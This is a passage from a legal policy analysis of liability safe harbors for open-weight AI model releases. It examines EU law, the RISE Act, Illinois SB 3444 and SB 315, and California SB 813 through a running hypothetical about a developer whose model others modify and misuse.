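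The AI Act exempts providers of some open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a license that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply if the provider monetizes the model, which can include selling technical support, or if the model poses "systemic risk," which is presumed for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

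Neither act gives D a right to compensation, though both can affect a claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A releaser exempt from a requirement can't violate it, so D can't use that requirement to invoke the presumption.

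The table shows how the three laws apply to three versions of A. The nonprofit publishes its model under a standard open-source license and earns nothing from it. The startup uses the same license but sells hosting and support. The large firm trained its model above the AI Act's threshold, and its license restricts use by major competitors.

| European law | A as a nonprofit | A as a startup | A as a large firm |
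|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Excluded, if a court accepts that published weights are open-source software | Covered for the paid service; arguable for the free download | Covered, because it has a commercial purpose and a restrictive license |
| Cyber Resilience Act (where the model falls within its scope) | Outside the act, or a steward with light duties | Probably a manufacturer, because it earns money from the model | Manufacturer |
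| AI Act's documentation exemption | Applies | Applies unless the hosting or support counts as monetizing the model | Doesn't apply |

It is uncertain whether open-weight models meet the condition in the nonprofit's first cell. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code the developer openly shares, but weights are not source code, and many releasers publish little else. Garcia and colleagues compare a weights-only release to freeware, a finished program that people can use for free but whose source code they can't see. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue more broadly that "open" versus "closed" is a false choice inherited from open-source software. Any harbor that depends on openness has to define which parts of a system the developer must publish, and under what terms.

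Atkinson's safe harbor requires a license that forbids commercial use, whereas the European exclusions apply to licenses that let people use the software freely, so a nonprofit could not satisfy both with the same license. Lawmakers could easily mix up the two requirements.

None of the three laws makes the open-source exception depend on whether the developer tested its model for dangers. A careful nonprofit and a careless one are treated the same until the AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply. These exceptions are easier to administer than a certificate, but they give developers no incentive to do safety work.

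### Choi's objection

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi observes that people on both sides of the debate over open AI tend to assume that the "open source" label brings automatic immunity. Critics have therefore tried to show that particular models don't deserve the label. Choi thinks this is the wrong argument, because liability shouldn't depend on whether a model is open.

Choi compares protecting open-model releases from liability to charitable immunity. American courts once barred many suits against charities, partly on the reasoning that damages would drain money donors had given for the public good. Most states abandoned or sharply limited the doctrine during the 20th century. A patient injured by a charity hospital's carelessness is as badly hurt as one injured by a commercial hospital's, and the old rule in effect made that patient pay for the charity's good works. Choi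 reasons similarly that the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply to an AI release, even if it is generous and very useful to society.

Choi's earlier article, *Tainted Source Code*, reached a similar conclusion about donated software through the law of tainted food and blood donations. At common law, giving food away instead of selling it does not change liability. Legislatures have created limited safe harbors. The federal Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act, for example, protects people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Many states have "blood shield" laws that generally protect blood suppliers from strict liability but not from negligence claims.

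These precedents suggest two different rules for open weights. A law modeled on the food statute would protect A unless A had been grossly negligent. Under the odds assumed earlier, that would cut D's expected recovery from $4 million to $1.5 million. A law modeled on the blood statutes would leave D's negligence claim intact. Europe's Product Liability Directive resembles the blood statutes in this respect, at least for noncommercial releasers. If A is a large firm that gives weights away to attract customers to its other products, it has a weak claim to either kind of protection, because the release is not really a charitable gift.

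Open-source software has escaped liability so far partly for practical reasons. Choi notes that contributors are often unpaid, scattered and anonymous, so an injured person may have nobody to sue. This describes open-source software better than open-weight models, because training a large model usually takes an identifiable organization with funding. Courts could therefore apply Choi's principle more easily to a model's developer than to the volunteers behind a typical software library.

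The main difficulty with Choi's position is that a releaser can't charge for most of the good it does. If A's free model helps thousands of small businesses, A collects nothing from them but may have to pay D in full, so A may decide not to publish the model even when publication would do more good than harm. Negligence law can partly account for this, since a jury deciding what was reasonable may weigh how useful the defendant's conduct was. Strict liability generally doesn't, so the objection is more serious for Arnold's proposal than for Choi's.

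### Knowledge and control

Slater instead argues that legal duties should reflect what an actor actually knows and controls, and that lawmakers shouldn't broadly require developers to monitor what others do with their work. Slater is writing about regulation, not tort law, and isn't defending an exemption for openness as such. But the principle suggests, in answer to Choi, that A deserves lighter treatment because it can't see or stop what B and C do, not because it was generous.

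The main example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and small teams often maintain, have no central accounts. The law also seemed to cover people who had only contributed code to a larger system. After open-source groups objected, legislators limited it to complete consumer products rather than their components, and excluded anyone who distributes software under a license that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

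The revision only partly follows the principle, because it excludes distributors based on their license, regardless of what they know or control. The exclusion was meant for volunteers, but a large company that sold an open-source operating system with its own user accounts could apparently use it too, even though the company could collect users' ages as easily as Apple can. Legislators may prefer a license test because a court can apply it by reading a document, while proving knowledge and control requires other evidence.

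Under Slater's principle, A would have no duty to watch every downloaded copy, because it can't, but it would still be responsible for how it trained and tested the model and for the decision to publish. Choi could accept most of this, because a court deciding whether A took reasonable care would ask what A knew and what it could have done. Slater and Choi could still disagree about the loss of control. A had full control until it published the weights, and it knew it would have none afterward. If a court looks only at A's control when C attacked D, publishing reduces A's responsibility, which is the perverse incentive Arnold warned about. If the court looks at the moment of release, A has to justify giving up control of a model that strangers could misuse.

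Basing the rule on "actual" knowledge also creates a problem. A large firm with a team of testers will usually know more about its model's dangers than a nonprofit with three engineers, so the rule would hold the firm to a higher standard. But the firm could lower that standard by testing less. Ordinary negligence law avoids this by also considering what the defendant should have known, and a safe harbor built on Slater's principle would need to do the same.

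## Immunity in exchange for published documents

Courts can establish what a developer published much more easily than what it knew. Two American bills would base immunity mainly on publication. The federal RISE Act would cover errors by AI products when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them for clients, and Illinois's SB 3444 would cover catastrophes. Neither has become law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits and gives developers no immunity.

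### What the RISE Act would protect

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with disclosure of how they train and instruct their models. The immunity would apply only when the person using the product is a professional who has specialized training and a license, owes professional duties to clients and exercises independent judgment. A doctor treating a patient would qualify, but the developer would have no immunity if a patient asked the same model about symptoms at home and then sued.

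The U.S. Congress text grants immunity for "errors." It defines an error as either an output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, or a failure to do something the developer presented the product as able to do. The first definition overlaps heavily with negligence, because a claimant in a negligence suit also has to show that the harm was foreseeable. The bill would therefore remove the most obvious claim against a careless developer, apparently whether the claimant is a client or a bystander. If an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation and a walkway collapsed, the developer could claim immunity against the injured pedestrians too.

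### The documents

Before deploying the product, the developer must publish a model card, a technical document that covers the product's training data sources, evaluation methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers." That standard could be low if every company published a thin card, or high if a court compared the developer with the best of its competitors. An injured person can dispute whether a card meets the standard, since a judge has to assess the card's rigor and not just confirm that it exists.

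The developer must also publish a model specification, meaning the instructions that shape how the product behaves. These include the system prompt (text the model receives before a user's first request, which the user normally can't see), any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. Companies often keep some of this material private, so the bill could give professionals and researchers information they don't have now. A developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must publish a written justification with each redaction.

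Finally, the developer must give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, its failure modes and the fields in which it is suitable.

The developer has 30 days to update the published documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that the late update causes and that occurs after the deadline. VentureBeat overstated the penalty when it reported that a developer who misses the deadline loses the shield. Suppose developer A discovers on March 1 that its model confuses two drugs with similar names. The missing update wouldn't remove A's immunity for a patient's injury on March 20, because A would still have time to publish it. It would remove A's immunity for an injury on April 10 if A still hadn't published the update and a warning would have prevented the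 injury.

### A doctor whom Company A has never met

The RISE Act wouldn't apply to C's attack on D. Suppose instead that B retrains A's model to recommend drug doses. C, a doctor, uses B's version, and D, a patient, receives ten times the correct dose and sues all three.

C still owes D the ordinary duties of a doctor and probably carries malpractice insurance, so the immunity is easier to defend than it would be if the only other defendants were anonymous or unable to pay. But C isn't liable merely because the treatment went wrong. If a careful doctor would have trusted the tool, D has no good claim against C, and the bill might also prevent D from recovering from the developer whose carelessness caused the error.

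A would have trouble meeting the immunity's requirement to provide documentation to professionals. A company that hosts its own model can show doctors a warning whenever they log in, but A has only its download page, and C, who got the model as part of B's software, may never have heard of A. A could argue that a prominent notice on the download page is enough, since the bill doesn't require proof that any particular professional received it. A could also use its license to require B to pass the notice on, though B might ignore the license. If a court decided that "provides" means actual delivery, most releasers would fail the condition whenever someone else packaged their model.

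A developer can correct its model card within 30 days and keep its immunity, but the correction won't change copies that people have already downloaded, and nobody has to tell those people about it. A company that hosts the model could fix the model as well as the card.

The bill also leaves unclear whether A's card covers B's version, because it attaches its conditions to "the artificial intelligence product" without defining the phrase. If B's version is still the same product, A's card meets the condition even though A never tested the model's advice on doses. If B's version is a new product, A may be one of its developers, because the definition includes anyone who substantially contributes to creating a product. A would then have needed to publish a card for B's version before its deployment, which is impossible if A didn't know that B was making it. Without the safe harbor, A would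 have to rely on ordinary negligence law and argue that B's retraining caused the error, which may be a good defense but lacks the certainty that a safe harbor is supposed to offer.

The model specification is easier to divide between A and B. A can publish its constitution and its guidance to raters, and B, who is also a developer under the bill, can publish the system prompt it wrote for doctors. But A's immunity shouldn't depend on whether B publishes its part, and the bill doesn't explain how a court should treat a product with several developers.

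The text does not mention open source or model weights. It covers anyone who makes a product available under their own name, including those who release model weights, but its conditions are suited to a company that supplies its product directly to professionals.

### The case for disclosure

Lummis presents the bill as an exchange in which developers are open about their products, professionals use judgment, and neither is liable for honest mistakes. According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability is holding back useful AI in medicine, law and finance, and professionals can't judge when to rely on tools they know little about. The finding about professionals is persuasive even to someone who dislikes the immunity. A doctor who can read about a model's failure modes has a better chance of catching an error before it reaches a patient, whereas a lawsuit can only compensate the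 patient afterward.

Some people who worry about much larger dangers from AI also liked the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, said his team had advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed it. VentureBeat reported three reservations: a company could keep its specification secret by accepting liability, 30 days might be too long in a crisis, and companies might redact too much.

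Any voluntary harbor lets companies stay out, so the bill would reveal least about those with the most to hide. Joining would often be an easy decision for open-weight developers, since many already publish a model card with their weights and would only have to add the specification and the notice to professionals. The public would gain less from giving them immunity, because it would already have much of the information.

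Kokotajlo wanted companies to explain why each redaction serves the public interest, which is more than the bill requires. The bill also does not assign an agency to check the explanations, so the first person with a reason to challenge a redaction might be an injured patient's lawyer.

The RISE Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. It was to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

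### SB 3444 and catastrophes

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 in February 2026. Its shield covers only "critical harms," which must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. C's attack on D would therefore fall outside the bill if C had directed it, even if it had cost D $1 billion. If C had given an AI agent a vague instruction and left it to do the rest, the parties would argue about how much human intervention is meaningful.

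Because the bill protects developers only from liability for the largest harms, a worse accident would sometimes cost the developer less. Suppose a model acting on its own destroys $900 million of property. If the owners have a 40% chance of proving negligence, their claims are worth $360 million. If the damage is $1.1 billion, the owners must prove recklessness, and at the 6% chance assumed earlier, their claims are worth $66 million. The developer would then have a reason to argue that the damage was greater than the owners thought.

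The safety protocol that a developer must publish and follow to earn the shield has to contain a high-level summary of:

- how the developer tests for foreseeable critical harms;
- the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, with an illustrative summary of what it might do if a model reaches them;
- its safeguards and how it judges whether they work;
- whether and how it uses outside assessors;
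- its cybersecurity, including how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it will monitor the model and respond to harm, to the extent that it deploys the model itself;
- how it decides that a model presents new risks and needs more assessment.

The developer must publish the transparency report when it releases the model. The report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about them. The developer may redact trade secrets and proprietary information from both documents without explaining why, so these rules are looser than the RISE Act's.

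The bill doesn't set a pass mark. The developer chooses the tests and the thresholds, and it can satisfy the item on outside assessment by stating that it doesn't use outside assessors. The main check on a developer that finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway is that it loses immunity if it was reckless. But a frank account of the danger in the transparency report would help victims prove recklessness, so the developer has a reason to be vague.

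### Four ways around the main conditions

A developer could also keep its immunity without publishing either document if it reasonably foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This would save work on minor updates, but the developer would make the comparison itself.

A developer that has produced a substantially similar protocol can qualify in two other ways. It can agree to follow the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. PPC Land (2026) connects that article to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU finalized in July 2025. Or the developer can sign an agreement that lets a federal agency examine its models, including for cyber and biological risks, and release information about evaluations of models that are already public. It must then certify to the Illinois attorney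 general that it has such an agreement. The federal option improves on the main conditions by bringing in an outside evaluator. But the developer would keep its immunity even if the evaluation went badly, unless the results made releasing the model reckless.

A developer could also rely on another state's substantially similar safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California and New York laws as having the same core requirements. A large developer could have argued that it earned immunity in Illinois by obeying California's law, as it already had to. California's law requires disclosure but doesn't offer that immunity.

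Unlike the deemed compliance clause in SB 315, these routes lead to the liability shield, so they would affect injured people. OpenAI had asked California's governor for ordinary deemed compliance in an August 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

The federal and European routes are also carelessly drafted. A developer that uses one of them "shall be deemed to have complied with subsection (a)," which contains both the publication requirements and the rule against intentional or reckless harm. A developer could therefore argue that it was immune even if it had been reckless. A court would probably reject this argument, since nobody can promise in advance that a particular disaster won't result from their recklessness, but the legislature could have avoided it by naming only the publication requirements.

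The entire act would cease to apply if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Developers would then lose their Illinois immunity even if the federal rules gave them none.

### What Company A would have to do

Suppose A spends $150 million training a model and publishes the weights and both documents. B removes the safeguards, and a group uses B's version to make a biological weapon that injures 300 people in Illinois. A is probably still immune, even though its report described only the original model. The bill covers harms that a frontier model "materially enabled" and doesn't require another report from A when B changes the weights.

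The victims could argue that B's version is a different model. But that might weaken their case, because they also need to connect their injuries to A's model. They would do better to argue that A was reckless, for example because it tested the model only with the safeguards in place even though its staff had warned that users could remove them.

SB 3444's only reference to weights concerns unreleased ones, so A would have to explain how it protects its weights before releasing them. The monitoring item applies only if A itself deploys the model, and the bill doesn't define "deploy." If publishing weights isn't deployment, A can leave monitoring out of its protocol, while a company that hosts its model would have to describe its monitoring to receive the same immunity. The bill doesn't require A to do anything else before release to make up for this.

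B, which only altered A's model, would have no immunity. The day after Cunningham filed SB 3444, another senator introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which treats businesses that substantially alter an AI product the same way SB 3502 does. Together with SB 3444, it would have shifted liability from A to B, but the 300 victims would gain nothing if B were an anonymous account on a hosting site.

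Even a valid shield might not help A much outside Illinois. People in every state can download the weights, and a court elsewhere could apply its own state's law to an injury there. The RISE Act would avoid this problem by overriding conflicting state claims.

### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. According to PPC Land, Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's global affairs team testified that inconsistent state requirements could cause friction without doing much for safety, and that state laws work best when they lead toward a common federal system. A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

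There is a reasonable argument that developers need legal certainty, because the risk of a single ruinous judgment could stop a nonprofit from releasing a useful model. But if the nonprofit has $20 million left after training, victims could collect roughly $20 million at most, even without immunity. When the developer is one of the largest companies, which are best able to pay for precautions, the same immunity could cost victims billions. The certainty would also be incomplete, because victims of a disaster would still sue over recklessness.

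Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Munis reports that SB 3261 would also make developers liable when a model causes a child severe emotional distress or physical injury.

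Two law professors criticized SB 3444 in the same article. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that fault typically doesn't matter when a company carries out a highly dangerous activity, and that intentional harm involving AI would be very hard to prove. Her first point describes strict liability fairly, but courts haven't yet applied it to the release of an AI model. Victims could also defeat the shield by proving recklessness instead of intent. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that companies would get near-total protection from the most extreme events in return for very little. This is the general objection that companies would get immunity for paperwork, and it is hard to answer for SB 3444 because the bill sets no pass mark.

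The bill was also unpopular. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supports stricter rules, said the group's poll of Illinois residents found 90% opposed to exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the question didn't mention the conditions attached to the exemption. Explaining them might have reduced the opposition, but most respondents would probably still have been opposed.

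Cunningham soon distanced himself from the shield, telling Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief and that Illinois would continue to hold companies responsible for negligence.

OpenAI followed in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path toward national standards. Some people had mistaken the company's silence about the harbor for an endorsement.

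That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 made publishing a protocol and report a condition of immunity but didn't require any developer to do so, so without the immunity companies would have had no legal reason to comply. Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI," according to Transformer. OpenAI may have cared more about consistent rules than about immunity, as Niedermeyer claimed, but the bill offered consistency by giving companies immunity for following other governments' rules.

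SB 3444 never received a committee vote. The Illinois General Assembly's bill history shows that the Senate extended the committee's deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists the same last action. The bill is formally pending until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027, but Illinois has since chosen a different approach.

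### SB 315: audits without immunity

That approach was SB 315, which Transformer describes as a continuation of SB 3261. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. The Illinois House passed it unanimously in late May over the objections of several trade groups, including one backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York, which have similar laws, account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

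The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Under the engrossed text, the version that passed the bill's first chamber, a large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

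The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides that its duties add to those under other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law." A developer sued for negligence can show the jury a favorable audit, but the plaintiff doesn't have to overcome an immunity or a presumption first.

An audit could even help D, because the published version might show that A skipped some of its own tests, giving D something specific to allege in the complaint. The law exempts the state's unredacted copies from public records requests, but A must also keep an unredacted copy, which D could request in discovery. A must keep it for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. For published weights, that could be a very long time, unless deployment ends when A takes down its own download page.

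SB 315 also fits open-weight models somewhat better than SB 3444 did. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights usually counts. A would have to issue a transparency report by the time it released the model. If A earned more than $500 million a year, the report would have to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Otherwise, A would only have to give basic information such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A would not have to monitor B's copy in either case. It might have to report a catastrophe involving B's version within 72 hours of learning about it, though it could dispute whether the altered version was still its model.

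By July, OpenAI was presenting the Illinois law as part of a national model. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the elements states should adopt. Liability protection isn't on the list. But Lehane argues that federal testing should shift safety policy from relying mainly on accountability after harm toward preventing it, which leaves room for a future request to limit lawsuits.

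The main objection to SB 315 was practical. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the technology trade association NetChoice argued that the law would penalize companies for not getting audits, even though frontier AI has no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. The 2028 start date gives auditors some time to develop methods, and the companies that endorsed the law evidently think they can comply. But the audits may not reveal much about whether a model is safe because, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, they check each company against its own standards. A company could write a lax framework, follow it and receive a good report.

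## Protection that depends on a private certificate

A state can approve private organizations to write standards and certify the models that meet them, whereas Illinois has auditors check companies against their own standards. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private certification that would have protected certificate holders from lawsuits. Both the certificates and the protection were gone from the bill by the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026.

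### Private regulators with government approval

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this kind of arrangement a regulatory market. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed technical rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their proposal, the government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of some type of accident, and licenses private regulators that can meet them. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its license.

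Companies would have to join Hadfield and Clark's scheme, but a voluntary scheme needs to offer them a reward for joining. In 2025 Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in which frontier developers that opted in to private certification would get protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. That protection would suit a company that has customers, but A would first have to show that B, who downloaded the weights free of charge, was a customer, and C never dealt with A.

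SB 813 was voluntary too. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote it, and its sponsor (in California, the outside group that proposes a bill) was Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects every version of the text, includes the findings from the 2025 versions. Those findings describe legal safeguards as an effective way to encourage responsible development and say that lower litigation risk leads to more investment. A legislature may also like this kind of reward because it costs the state very little, since the burden falls on people like D, who give up claims.

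The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that a certificate might be reward enough, since it would help a developer win the trust of customers and government buyers. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, added that a developer could already tell a jury it had met a certifier's standards. If the standards were good, the developer would probably win anyway, so a complete defense would matter most when they were bad. This is a strong argument against a complete defense, but it doesn't account for the millions that even a careful developer may spend on a trial, which a defense that ends the case early would save.

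### From application to certificate

Under the May 2025 version of the bill, A could have sought a certificate from a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO). According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would first have had to designate at least one MRO for a renewable three-year term, after considering the applicant's staff, plan and independence from the AI industry. A coalition of advocacy groups objected that the attorney general would have to designate an MRO even if no applicant was good enough.

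The plan had to explain how the MRO would audit developers, how it would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and how developers would report incidents to it. The plan also had to specify how long a certificate would last and how much a model could change before it needed a new one. The attorney general could reject a plan but couldn't modify it.

Once designated, the MRO would check whether A had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices before and after release. It could use outside security firms to attack the model to look for weaknesses. "Heightened care" sounds stricter than the reasonable care that negligence law requires, but the bill didn't define it, and the California Chamber of Commerce asked what it meant.

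If A passed, the MRO would certify the model. The March 2025 text didn't make clear whether a certificate covered a developer or a particular model, and McNerney's amendments applied it to the model. That was sensible, because a developer that was careful with one model may not be careful with the next.

The MRO had to decertify any model that stopped meeting its requirements. The attorney general could revoke the MRO's designation if its plan was materially misleading, if it systematically ignored the plan, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. But the Judiciary Committee noted that the bill did not specify how the attorney general would learn of these problems, apart from the MRO's annual report and its audit of itself.

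The bill also departed from Hadfield and Clark on who sets the targets. The attorney general had to decide whether an MRO's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk," but the bill didn't define "acceptable." A later version from January 2026 required each certifier to propose its own definition, measurable targets, and the data it would use. The state could then have checked results against those targets, though the certifier would still have chosen them.

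### Certifiers that depend on their customers

A private certifier would presumably earn its income from the developers it judges. Suppose A pays $1 million for a certificate. Under the March 2025 version, the certificate would cut the expected cost of D's claim from $4 million to $0.1 million, saving A $3.9 million on that claim alone. A would therefore have reason to look for a certifier that was likely to approve its model, and certifiers would have reason to be lenient to win A's business. The Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom. It also noted that the worst penalty an MRO could face for any misconduct was losing its designation.

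This problem arises partly because the certificate protects developers from lawsuits. A certificate from a lenient certifier whom nobody trusts does little for a developer's reputation, but the legal protection makes it valuable as long as the state still recognizes the certifier. A legislature that offers more protection will therefore attract more developers, but it will also need to supervise the certifiers more closely. Making certifiers liable for careless certificates would give them more to lose, but SB 813 didn't do so.

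Fathom, which proposed the rules, might have become one of very few sellers of a valuable certificate. The Judiciary Committee described it as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO." Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify, and the opposing coalition wasn't sure that anyone but Fathom could. Fathom's interest doesn't show that the proposal was bad, since the people who know most about evaluating AI are also the most likely to propose a system for it. But the original safeguard was weak, because each MRO would have audited its own board, finances and funding sources.

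Having only a few certifiers would at least reduce the pressure to compete by being lenient. It could also make certificates expensive, which would put nonprofits at the same disadvantage as under Public Knowledge's proposal.

McNerney strengthened the safeguards in stages. The amendments he accepted in April 2025 required the attorney general to set minimum requirements for the plans and to write conflict-of-interest rules, under which MROs would report on their directors and donors and disclose what they earned from certification. The January 2026 version moved the job of designating certifiers to a new state commission. Its members could not work for an AI developer or deployer, or own shares in AI companies except through funds, and they would have to wait a year after leaving before taking a job with a certifier. These rules protected the commissioners' independence, but certifiers would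 still have depended on developers for business.

Giving private bodies public powers can also cause legal trouble. *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, generally favored the bill because the bill would reward developers for acting early instead of leaving AI safety to litigation. But it compared the certifiers with FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, which grew out of voluntary associations and gradually acquired enforcement powers. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to letting FINRA expel a brokerage without adequate government oversight. The comparison with SB 813 is loose, because an expelled broker can't do business, while a developer that lost its certificate would lose only a legal defense and could still release models. The legal risk would be greater if a later law made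 certification compulsory.

### Decertifying a model that people already have

Under both 2025 versions, A's protection depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury happened, not at release. Suppose the MRO decertifies A's model on June 1 after learning that users can remove its safeguards in an hour. If C attacks D on May 20, A can use the affirmative defense in the March 2025 version, and D's claim is worth $0.1 million. If C attacks on June 10, A has no defense and the claim is worth $4 million, even though A has done nothing differently.

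A company that hosts its model can respond to decertification by switching the model off, but A can't recall the copies. Suppose ten people suffer losses like D's, four before June 1 and six afterward. A's expected liability is $24.4 million, nearly all of it from the last six. A company that hosted the same model and switched it off on June 1 would have prevented those six losses and would expect to pay $0.4 million.

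The difference is defensible because A created a danger that it couldn't undo, and people hurt by it after an expert has withdrawn approval have a good case for compensation. But this is awkward for a safe harbor whose main benefit to developers is predictability. A would know its legal position on the day of release but could lose its protection at any time afterward, for copies it no longer controls. An open-weight developer would therefore get less from the certificate than a closed one, and would have less reason to apply.

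A legislature could instead make the protection permanent for any copy made while the certificate was valid. That would give A certainty, but the certifier would lose its main means of getting A to respond to new dangers. It might be better to let A keep the protection for existing copies if it promptly did what it still could, such as warning users and asking hosting sites to remove the model. Losing certification would matter less to A under the rebuttable presumption that replaced the affirmative defense. If the presumption reduced D's claim to $3 million, decertification would cost A only $1 million for each later injury.

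B's changes raise a separate problem. Each MRO would have set technical thresholds for when an updated model needed a new certificate. That works when developers update their own models, because they can apply again. But if B's fine-tuning crossed the threshold, B's version would have no certificate, and A might lose its defense because of a change it didn't know about. If B's removal of the safeguards didn't cross the threshold, A would keep its defense even though nobody had tested the model that hurt D.

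McNerney's January 2026 version was the first to mention fine-tuning. It required certifiers to plan how they would monitor the risks of fine-tuned and modified models and get developers and deployers to disclose those risks. A can't disclose changes it doesn't know about, so the certifier would have had to look for altered versions on hosting sites itself. The certifier could also order corrective action and revoke the certificate if the developer didn't comply in time, but A couldn't correct B's copy.

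Certifiers would have had their own reasons to be wary of open weights. The attorney general could revoke an MRO's designation after a certified model caused significant harm, so C's attack might have put the MRO out of business, and telling A to fix the model wouldn't have prevented that. A cautious MRO might have refused to certify open-weight models, or it might have tested them with the safeguards removed, which would have been much better. The bill also didn't specify what would happen to an MRO's other certificates if it lost its designation. If they lapsed, A could have lost its protection because of another company's model.

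### How the protection disappeared

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. McNerney replaced the whole text with the AI proposal in March and kept amending it for a year and a half. The table shows what the main versions would have meant for D's $10 million claim against A, using the odds assumed earlier.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves certifiers | Effect of a certificate or audit on D's claim | D's expected recovery |
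|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defense that only intent defeats | $0.1 million |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption that A took reasonable care | $3 million to $4 million |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None stated | $4 million |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | None stated | $4 million |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit counts as evidence | About $4 million |
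| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | An audit counts as evidence | About $4 million |

McNerney removed the presumption on January 5, 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for senators later that month, doesn't give a reason. Its section on costs still describes the presumption, in wording carried over from May 2025.

The bill's history suggests some possible reasons. The Senate Appropriations Committee had held the bill in May 2025, ending its chances for that year. Its staff had warned that the attorney general might face significant costs, and that the presumption could burden the courts by encouraging people to sue. It is hard to see why a presumption in favor of developers would encourage lawsuits, although arguments about certificates might have made trials longer.

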